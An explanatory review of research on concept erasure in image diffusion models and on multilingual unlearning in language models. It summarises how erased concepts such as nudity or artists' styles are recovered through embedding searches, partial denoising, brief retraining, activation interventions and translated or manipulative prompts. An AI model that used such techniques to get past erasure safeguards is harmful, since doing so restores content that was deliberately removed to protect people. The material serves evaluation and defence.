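### Three possible locations

The concept might remain in the text encoder. The encoder's embeddings for "nudity" would then already describe what to draw, and the denoiser would need only general abilities, such as rendering skin and limbs, to produce the image.

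The concept might instead lie in the cross-attention layers, which link words to images. The embedding would then be little more than a label that $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn into visual content.

The concept might instead remain in the denoiser's self-attention and convolutional layers, which process image features. These layers could then still draw the concept, and a prompt would only trigger it.

Each hypothesis predicts that completely erasing a concept where the model stores it will work in every language. An erasure anywhere else blocks only some routes to the concept, and a Spanish prompt may still reach it through another.

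| If the concept lies in | After erasure in the text encoder | After erasure in cross-attention (ESD-x, UCE, MACE) | After erasure in the other denoiser layers (ESD-u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text encoder | Spanish stays erased | Spanish can return | Spanish can return |
| The cross-attention link | Spanish can return | Spanish stays erased | Spanish can return |
| The denoiser's visual knowledge | Spanish can return | Spanish can return | Spanish stays erased |

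Since few erasures are complete, translated prompts are a poor way to choose between these hypotheses. If "desnudez" brings nudity back after UCE, UCE may have edited the wrong part of the model or edited the right part too narrowly. The concept could also be spread over all three.

### Finishing another model's picture

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model still steers towards the concept but has become unlikely to produce it, so it produces something similar instead. This distinction resembles the one between suppression and removal, but it adds a prediction about what appears in the concept's place.

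Seven erasure methods were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artists' styles as targets. Four of them were UCE, RECE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The fifth, gradient ascent, trains the denoiser directly to make the target less likely. Task Vector trains the denoiser to draw the target more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and trains the model against them.

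In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for a picture of the target, and the erased model ran the rest. In another, a program searched for an input embedding that made the erased model draw the target. The table shows the preprint's figures for the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target. The last column shows the same measure for unrelated concepts.

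| | Prompt names the target | After embedding search | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
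| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

After UCE, the model almost never generates the target from scratch, but it finishes 62.1% of the pictures that the original model has begun, compared with 78.0% for the original model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues report on their project page that the original prompt was enough to recover concepts in this kind of test, so new wording can't explain why the erased model does better when a picture is already begun.

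When given the same kind of half-finished pictures, the model erased with gradient ascent produced the target in only 3.2% of cases. This is evidence that the information about the target already in a half-finished picture is not enough for just any model to complete it. Gradient ascent also damages unrelated concepts, but their fall from 75.0% to 52.2% is too small to account for the target's fall from 62.1% to 3.2%.

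Their other tests are harder to interpret. When the models filled in the masked centre of a picture, the classifier detected the target in at least 61.7% of the results for every method, but its input also included the unmasked part of the picture. In a test with extra randomness at each step, the target appeared in 30.7% of images after ESD-x and 21.9% after UCE. These rates count the best of several attempts, and the UCE model already reached about 17% with an ordinary random sampler.

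The images that replaced the target mostly fit the two descriptions. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to converge on one substitute, while the two ESD variants produced varied images. But the grouping isn't strict. Task Vector resisted the embedding search but still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and Lu, Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

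### Starting from an existing picture

An empty prompt removes the influence of wording. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used one to test ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten everyday classes as targets, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck". They ran the denoising process in reverse on a picture of the target to obtain starting noise from which a model can rebuild the picture. They also tested embeddings learned from pictures of the target. The table shows how often an object detector found the target, in percent.

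| | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the target | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Receler's adversarial training helps against learned embeddings but not much against starting noise, which doesn't pass through the text encoder. With starting noise from the original model, the empty prompt brought back the most targets. The prompt that named the target brought back the fewest, only about 13 points more than ordinary generation. Part of the erasure therefore seems to act only when the prompt names the target. This is expected from UCE's equations, because an edit that changes the response to the embedding of "cat" has little effect when the prompt is empty.

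But this starting noise encodes a particular picture in detail, and a model might rebuild a picture of something it has never learned to draw. Another experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that the picture contributed a lot. When the erased model also produced the starting noise, the target returned in 93% to 95% of images with an empty prompt. When the researchers replaced the target's area with fresh noise partway through generation, the rate dropped to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE.

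Weng and colleagues conclude that existing methods disrupt the alignment between text and images instead of fully removing concepts. The empty-prompt results alone don't establish this, because so much of the target came from the supplied picture. The half-finished pictures are better evidence, since some erased models completed them and others didn't.

### Retraining an erased model

A model that relearns an erased concept very quickly may never have lost it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects and five styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or UCE, then briefly trained the model further. In some runs they reversed ESD's training objective, and in others they used a few example pictures of the target.

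The original model drew a recognisable object in 74.9% of images, and ESD reduced this to 0.5%. Retraining with the reversed objective raised it to 76.7%, and retraining on example pictures raised it to 47.0%. UCE reduced the original figure to 11.2%, and the same two kinds of retraining raised it to 48.8% and 58.3%. Retraining took less than seven minutes on one graphics card in the case that was timed.

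Liu and Zhang infer that both methods suppress concepts but leave the underlying representations largely intact. Their results don't fully support this, because further training can also teach a model something new. People normally train a model on example pictures to add a person or object it has never learned. In the style tests, the score for Caravaggio rose from 0.099 after ESD to 0.971 after this training, more than four times the original model's 0.226. Restoring the old ability alone would be unlikely to raise the score so far above the original.

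The reversed objective has a similar problem. In Liu and Zhang's formula, the training target appears to come from the original model, which would supply the missing knowledge, but elsewhere they describe the signals as coming from the erased model. If the erased model learned the object much faster than a model never trained on it, that would be good evidence that something had remained.

### Inserting signals between the layers

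Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, kept the prompt and the weights fixed and intervened inside the denoiser. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model and used the same dictionary to compare that model with the erased one.

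One experiment used pairs of prompts that described the same scene with a cat or with a dog to find features that responded to the cat in the original model and responded less after erasure. The original model's pattern for those features was then added back into the erased model as it generated new scenes. As a control, the same values were put on randomly chosen features.

The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target after the intervention. These images come from cases selected because the erased model suppressed the target before the intervention.

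| | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 62 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck | 96 | 79 | 62 | 34 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 56 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 77 |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 55 | 78 | 91 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0 | 15 | not tested |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With random features, none of these figures was above 8%, so the targets returned because of the particular features, not because any disturbance undoes the erasure. For objects and nudity, the erased models could evidently still turn the right internal signal into something the detector recognised.

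However, the signal came from the original model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may have assembled the target from the information they supplied. Some images contained only the target's texture or parts of the target. The rates are also somewhat optimistic because each is the stronger result from two ways of choosing layers. The low figures for Pikachu and Van Gogh don't show that those concepts are gone, since a different signal or strength might have worked.

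### Tracing attributes through the original model

Before these audits, researchers had tried to locate concepts in unedited models. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing, which earlier work had used to trace facts to the middle layers of language models. The procedure compares three runs of Stable Diffusion, the first of which is normal. In the second, noise corrupts the embedding of a word such as "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer fits the prompt. The third repeats the corrupted run but copies in the activity of a single layer from the normal run. If the picture fits the prompt again, the layer counts as causal for the attribute that the word specifies.

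They traced objects, styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the corrupted word or name, could restore the picture. This was true for all four attributes. In the denoiser, they found causal layers in many places, and these differed between attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, but one in the middle of the network mattered for actions.

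These results suggest that concepts are stored in the text encoder and the denoiser's visual layers, not in the link between them. But causal tracing copies activity into a layer from a run with the correct prompt. It therefore finds layers that pass on enough information to restore the picture, which may not be the layers where the model stores the concept. The word's information starts to spread to other tokens in the first layer of the text encoder, and that could be enough to make this layer causal.

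The later paper *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reached a different answer for other models. It reports that causal tracing failed to locate knowledge in Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, but that direct interventions in the cross-attention layers showed that a small fraction of the denoiser's layers controlled styles, objects and facts. The two papers may not conflict, because a cross-attention layer could control whether a style appears without being able to restore it by itself.

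### Erasing in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues used their finding to build an erasure method, Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in the text encoder's first self-attention layer. The edit takes less than a second and uses a least-squares formula much like UCE's to map, for example, "Van Gogh" to "painting". It removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning the denoiser did, but the same edit in any later self-attention layer of the encoder had no useful effect.

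Nudity was harder to erase in this way. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that Diff-QuickFix lowered the share of unsafe images on one benchmark from 24.8% to 7.1%. However, the score for how well images matched ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. A stronger variant, which pushed the first block's output for the target towards random vectors, reduced the unsafe share to 0.75% and the caption score to 0.187. They attribute this damage to the early layers, whose features many concepts share.

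Their own method, HiRM, changes the weights in one place to erase a representation in another. It trains only the first block of the text encoder, but its loss acts on the output of the last:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\,h_t^{(L)} - \kappa\,\hat{r}_t\,\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's output for token $t$ of a prompt that names the target, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random direction, and $\kappa$ sets its length. A second version replaces the random direction with the output for a broader category, such as "painting". Lee and colleagues report that HiRM keeps a good balance between erasing the target and preserving other content, and that combining it with erasure in the denoiser makes the model more robust.

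HiRM's success doesn't show whether the first block or the last contains the concept. The edit works because whatever the first block does to "nudity" affects every later block. For a translated prompt, where HiRM edits the weights could matter more than where it computes the loss. The last block may produce almost the same output for "Nacktheit" as for "nudity", but the first block receives different tokens, and training on English prompts may barely change how it handles them.

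*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between editing and storage even more clearly, because it trains the whole text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged. A language model pairs each prompt that contains the target with a harmless one, such as "a topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, learns to identify which kind of prompt an embedding came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this by making the two kinds of embedding alike. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

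Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the image generator draws the target when it receives the embeddings $z$. Averaging $h(z)$ over prompts that contain the target gives their risk, $R_c$, and averaging it over the harmless prompts gives $R_a$. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$R_c \;\le\; R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d,$$

where $d$ measures how well the best classifier in a suitable family can tell the two groups of embeddings apart. If it can do no better than chance, $d$ is zero, and prompts for the target are no more likely to produce it than harmless ones.

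TEA can thus lower $R_c$ almost to zero without changing $h$. The generator would still draw the target if it received the old embeddings, so the denoiser could keep all its visual knowledge of the target even if the text encoder edit worked perfectly. The same reasoning applies to other parts of the model, because breaking any step of generation can stop the concept from appearing, wherever the model stores it.

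The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the two groups. If both groups are in English, it guarantees nothing about German prompts, whose embeddings may still fall where $h$ is high. Farashah and colleagues report strong resistance to adversarial English prompts, which may help with translations but doesn't establish resistance to them. An erasure in the text encoder is also lost if that encoder is replaced. Kumar and colleagues give this as a reason for editing the layer after it instead.

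### Flux and other newer models

The four audits report their main results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where text and image share attention layers, the link and the visual knowledge are much harder to separate, and even ESD and UCE need some adaptation.

Researchers disagree on whether ESD works on these models. FLUX predicts a direction from noise towards an image, while ESD's original loss uses predicted noise. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) therefore treats ESD as incompatible and leaves it out of its FLUX experiments. But *SHIFT* (2026) uses ESD's official code, in its ESD-x setting, as a baseline on FLUX.1. ESD's formula needs only the difference between predictions with and without a prompt, which FLUX can also provide, so the obstacle doesn't seem fundamental.

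*GEM* (2026) adapts both ESD and concept ablation to FLUX by training the query and key matrices in the blocks that combine text and image. It leaves out Receler and STEREO, two of the methods that did better than plain ESD in tests on older models, because the methods or their existing code didn't work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

UCE carries over more easily because it edits linear maps and doesn't depend on what the model predicts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* reports that UCE erases objects effectively on FLUX, but its score for preserving other concepts falls by 23.9% on average, compared with 0.6% for the paper's own method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE erased single objects with hardly any effect on the others.

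Methods that act before the shared layers avoid some of these difficulties. Lee and colleagues transferred a text encoder erased with HiRM to FLUX without further training, and Farashah and colleagues report that TEA had the lowest attack success rate among the methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Kumar and colleagues' replacement layer removed styles on FLUX up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods. These results suggest that editing at the input to the image network is convenient, but they don't show how much of an erased concept the network could still generate if the right signal reached it by another route.

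### Which hypotheses survive

The comparison between ESD-x and ESD-u is the most useful for locating the concept, because the two variants share a training objective, but ESD-x changes cross-attention and ESD-u changes the other layers. ESD-u left less to recover in every test by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, with 31.8% compared with 65.9% for ESD-x after the embedding search, and 36.9% compared with 54.8% for half-finished pictures. In the audit by Shi and colleagues, ESD-u's rate was no higher than ESD-x's for any of the 13 concepts.

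If the concept lay only in the cross-attention link, editing that link (ESD-x) should have left less of it behind than editing the rest of the denoiser (ESD-u). The results fit better with visual knowledge spread through the denoiser's other layers, as the causal tracing also suggested. But ESD-u changes more weights than ESD-x, and might weaken the target just by altering more of the model. ESD-u also leaves much of the concept recoverable, so changing these layers isn't sufficient to remove it. The training objective matters too, since the figures for gradient ascent are much lower.

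The evidence on the text encoder is weaker. ESD, UCE and MACE all leave it unchanged, so in most of these tests it could still supply a full description of the target whenever the prompt named it. The strict view that the denoiser itself contains no information about the concept fits badly with the car pictures of Gandikota and colleagues, in which self-attention contributed to the car even without the word. The rebuilt pictures in *M-ErasureBench* also required no text, but they started from noise that encoded the target. A cleaner test would give the original denoiser half-finished pictures and an empty prompt. If it could finish a cat from a vague outline, it would have to contain some information about cats that didn't come from the encoder.

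When UCE and gradient ascent were tested with half-finished pictures, one model could usually still complete the target and the other almost never could. Translated prompts could not have shown this difference if both models had failed to draw the concept from them. The translated results of Moon and colleagues also don't favour any of the three locations. ESD kept about half of the original model's NSFW output both in English and in translation, which could happen wherever the concept lies. TEA freezes the image generator, which by design can still draw the target, so a test in Spanish or German would measure only how many ways of prompting for it the new encoder had blocked.

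## Forgetting across languages in language models

Researchers have tested erasure across languages much more thoroughly in language models than in image models. In language models they call it unlearning, and they usually try to make the model forget a set of facts. Several studies use TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They train a model on all the authors, train it to forget two of them, and then ask about those two in several languages. Because the authors don't exist, the model can know about them only from this training.

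### Which languages forget together

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, translated TOFU into nine other languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual language model, on all ten versions. They then trained the model to forget the two TOFU authors in one language at a time. One of their methods, gradient difference, lowers the probability of the correct answers about these authors while continuing to train the model on the other authors. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers that probability, but changes the model less as the probability falls.

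The table shows the length-adjusted probability of the correct answers about the two authors after unlearning in English only. The last column comes from a model that never learned about them.

| Question in | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
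| Korean | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly stays within one language. This fits NPO, but gradient difference removed three quarters of the probability in French and only an eighth in Hindi. Some of this wider effect may be general damage to the model, because the probability of correct English answers about the other authors also fell from 0.98 to 0.74, compared with a fall to 0.96 under NPO.

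They tested whether transfer could be predicted from three measures of language distance in URIEL, a database of language features. Syntactic distance, which measures differences in grammar, was the best predictor, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.40 for the three methods they tried. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in speech sound inventories and 0.12 to 0.17 for other phonological differences. Even syntactic distance accounts for at most 16% of the variation. For example, Korean grammar is very unlike English grammar, but Korean lost almost as much as French. Distance also can't explain why transfer differs by direction. With a variant of gradient difference, unlearning in Russian reduced the English probability to 20% of its original value, while unlearning in English reduced the Russian probability only to 38%.

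The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts. When the researchers trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that link a nationality to a trait such as wealth, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. Learning a single replacement answer may carry over to other languages more easily than forgetting many separate facts. However, the researchers had to add a term to the loss function to stop the model from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions, so part of the effect could be a general shift towards "Unknown".

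In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied both the language in which the model learned the facts and the language in which it unlearned them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, then trained it, in the same language or another, to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers. A separate model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, which gave a score out of 100.

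Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish-trained model's score on Turkish questions from 99 to 44, and the German-trained model's score on German questions from 90 to 49. The Russian-trained model's score fell only from 95 to 85, and the Chinese-trained model's stayed at 82. Xiang and colleagues report that transfer is strongest between languages that share both a script and a family, but the Turkish score fell more than the German one, even though Turkish shares only its script with English and German shares both. Script therefore seems to matter more than family here, although five languages are too few to separate the effect of script from that of how much text in each language the model was trained on.

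### Understanding a question and answering it

The Turkish result is surprising because the same model scored only 11 on English questions before unlearning. When asked about the authors in English, the model apparently retrieved the right facts but couldn't express them in English. Xiang and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer in the language they had learned the facts in. The English-trained model's score on German questions rose from 11 to 72 when it could answer in English. Unlearning also tended to transfer more between pairs of languages where these gains were larger, with a correlation of 0.50.

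A model can also appear to have lost facts it still retains if it answers in an unexpected language. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then had them unlearn some of the people in English only. On a test that compares an answer's wording with the correct answer, Qwen2 then scored zero on the unlearned people in every language except Chinese. It also scored close to zero on the people it was supposed to retain, because it now answered nearly every question in Chinese. When ChatGPT compared meanings instead, Qwen2 was right on 50% of the questions about the unlearned people and 92% of those about the others.

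Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training only lowered the probability of particular English words, so the model could meet the training objective by switching to Chinese words with the same meaning. The switching almost disappeared when they ran the unlearning in all five languages. The 50% figure is rough. Some questions, such as those about gender and religion, have only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would get about 20% right overall. All the scores are also multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test covered only two people.

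Xiang and colleagues looked inside the model for the same distinction. They measured how similar the model's internal activity was for an English question and its translations. Unlearning hardly changed this similarity in the early and middle layers, and most of the change came in the later layers, which prepare the answer. (A different analysis did separate the model's activity on Chinese questions before and after unlearning by layer 10, so the middle layers were not completely unchanged.)

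The researchers then reversed much of the unlearning without any retraining. They made a second model forget a different group of authors, recorded how this changed its activity on English questions, and subtracted that change from the activity of the first model. This recovered more than half of the lost English score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma2-9B, along with some of the losses in other languages. Random changes of the same size recovered much less. These figures are upper estimates, because the researchers chose the strength of the correction using the same facts they were trying to recover. But the correction contained none of those facts, so the ones it recovered must still have been in the model.

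### Choosing which layer to edit

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, argue that unlearning fails to transfer when it changes the wrong layers. On their account, early layers process the words of a particular language, middle layers represent meanings in a form that languages share, and late layers turn those meanings back into words. Their method, MUTE, edits one of the shared layers in four steps:

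1. It runs the same questions through the model in several languages and measures how well the languages agree at each layer. For each language it makes a table of how similar the questions are to one another. A measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the tables.
2. It measures how strongly each layer groups text by language. If $S_l$ is the similarity of two questions at layer $l$, the score is

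$$\text{LRDS}_l = \mathbb{E}\big[S_l \mid \text{same language}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S_l \mid \text{different languages}\big],$$

where the two questions always have different meanings. A score near zero means that the language makes little difference.

3. It keeps the layers with above-average CKA and an LRDS close to the minimum. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 8 to 23.
4. It chooses one of these layers, freezes all the others and runs an existing unlearning method in a few languages.

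The main experiment used RMU, which trains the chosen layer to produce a fixed random vector for material the model should forget and its original output for everything else. Li and colleagues taught the model school chemistry, history and law in seven languages. They then unlearned chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and held back German, French, Hindi and Italian for testing. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

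| Edited layer | Chemistry, training languages | Chemistry, held-back languages | History and law, training languages | History and law, held-back languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

The edit at layer 2 was too shallow. It erased chemistry but also nearly all the history and law in the held-back languages, presumably because it damaged the basic processing of those languages. SimNPO, a relative of NPO that computes its loss from the model's final answers, did much less damage when it changed only an early layer. Chemistry fell to 0.7%, while history and law averaged 55.3%, down from 59.1%.

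The edit at layer 30 erased nothing, even in English. Li and colleagues explain that the layer is too deep, because earlier layers have already retrieved the fact. But forcing random activity so close to the output should still garble the answer, and the history and law scores didn't change at all, so the training at that layer may have been too weak.

MUTE was tested on twelve languages only with Qwen-2.5-7B, where it was less effective. It left chemistry at 15.8%, compared with 33.7% after an edit that was too deep. Li and colleagues describe the result on Llama as genuine removal, because the probability of the correct English answer at intermediate layers fell from 29% to 1.5%. However, MUTE does not change the weights of the layers it does not edit, so facts stored there may still exist while those layers receive scrambled input. A correction like the one Xiang and colleagues used would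 be a stronger test.

Other methods can improve transfer without choosing a layer in this way. *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared LingTea, a multilingual unlearning method, with three general unlearning methods. The models learned and unlearned facts in four languages, and the researchers also tested them in four additional languages, two of which use non-Latin scripts. They tuned every method to preserve the remaining facts about equally well. LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the training languages, and its lead was clearer in the additional languages. The comparison didn't include MUTE.

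### Why one study found so little leakage

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found far less remaining knowledge in other languages. They used four methods to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget two TOFU authors, then translated the 40 questions about those authors into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) crossed their threshold for leakage. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Manipulative English prompts, such as false claims of authority, succeeded 73% to 84% of the time on the same models, though by a different measure.

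The studies differ most in how the model learned the facts.

| | Learned in | Unlearned in | Result in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | Ten languages | English | 25% to 88% of the probability remains (gradient difference) |
| Hwang and colleagues (2025) | Five languages | English | 36% to 64% of answers still correct (Qwen2) |
| Li and colleagues | Seven languages | Three languages | About 1% of answers still correct (Llama, layer 9) |
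| Gupta and colleagues | English | English | 2.95% of answers over the threshold |

A model that learned facts only in English may have little to leak in other languages. Before any unlearning, the English-trained model of Xiang and colleagues scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages. Gupta and colleagues don't report a multilingual leakage rate from before unlearning, so their figure can't be turned into a retention ratio. If the earlier rate had been 10%, the ratio would be about 0.3, far from complete forgetting.

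Their leakage threshold also depends on shared words because it uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference answer. A correct answer in other words or another language can therefore score close to zero. Farashah and colleagues left ROUGE out of their study because it didn't work well across languages. The German leakage rate was exactly 10%, or four of 40 questions, for all four methods. This suggests that the same few questions crossed the threshold with every method, perhaps because their answers repeat words from the question.

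### What carries over to image models

Images have no language, so a concept can't go undetected because an erased image model switched to Chinese, and a detector works the same way for every prompt. The denoiser also doesn't need to turn a meaning back into German or Turkish words, the step Xiang and colleagues found to be the main bottleneck. A translated image prompt is more like a German question that a language model may answer in English. If the text encoder maps the translated word to the concept, the output language can't prevent the concept from appearing. Leakage rates from language models may therefore underestimate leakage in image models.

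Tests of concept erasure in Stable Diffusion also need a baseline, because the model was trained mainly on English captions and so resembles the language models that learned their facts only in English.

Text-to-image diffusion models have a separate text encoder and denoiser, so the risk of an edit depends on which one it changes. ESD, UCE and MACE leave the encoder unchanged, so they can't damage its ability to process other languages as the edit at layer 2 did. Diff-QuickFix and HiRM could, because they edit the encoder's first layers. HiRM might do less harm to other languages than a method that directly sets the output of an early layer, because it computes its loss at the end of the encoder, much as SimNPO computes its loss from the final answer. This suggestion rests only on an analogy with one comparison in a language model.

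MUTE's search for shared layers could also work on a multilingual text encoder, since it needs only translated prompts and the encoder's internal activations. CLIP may have no shared layers for languages it handles poorly. Editing a single layer of the denoiser would probably be less effective than editing one in a language model, because every cross-attention layer receives the text embeddings directly and the unedited layers could still pass on the concept.

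Language distance is harder to apply to image models. A one-word prompt such as "Nacktheit" has almost no grammar, so shared script and word fragments may predict its effect better than syntactic distance does. The amounts of forgetting may also differ, because most of these language models learned invented facts in brief extra training, while Stable Diffusion learned about nudity and Van Gogh during its original training. Xiang and colleagues caution that unlearning may work differently on knowledge from a model's original training.
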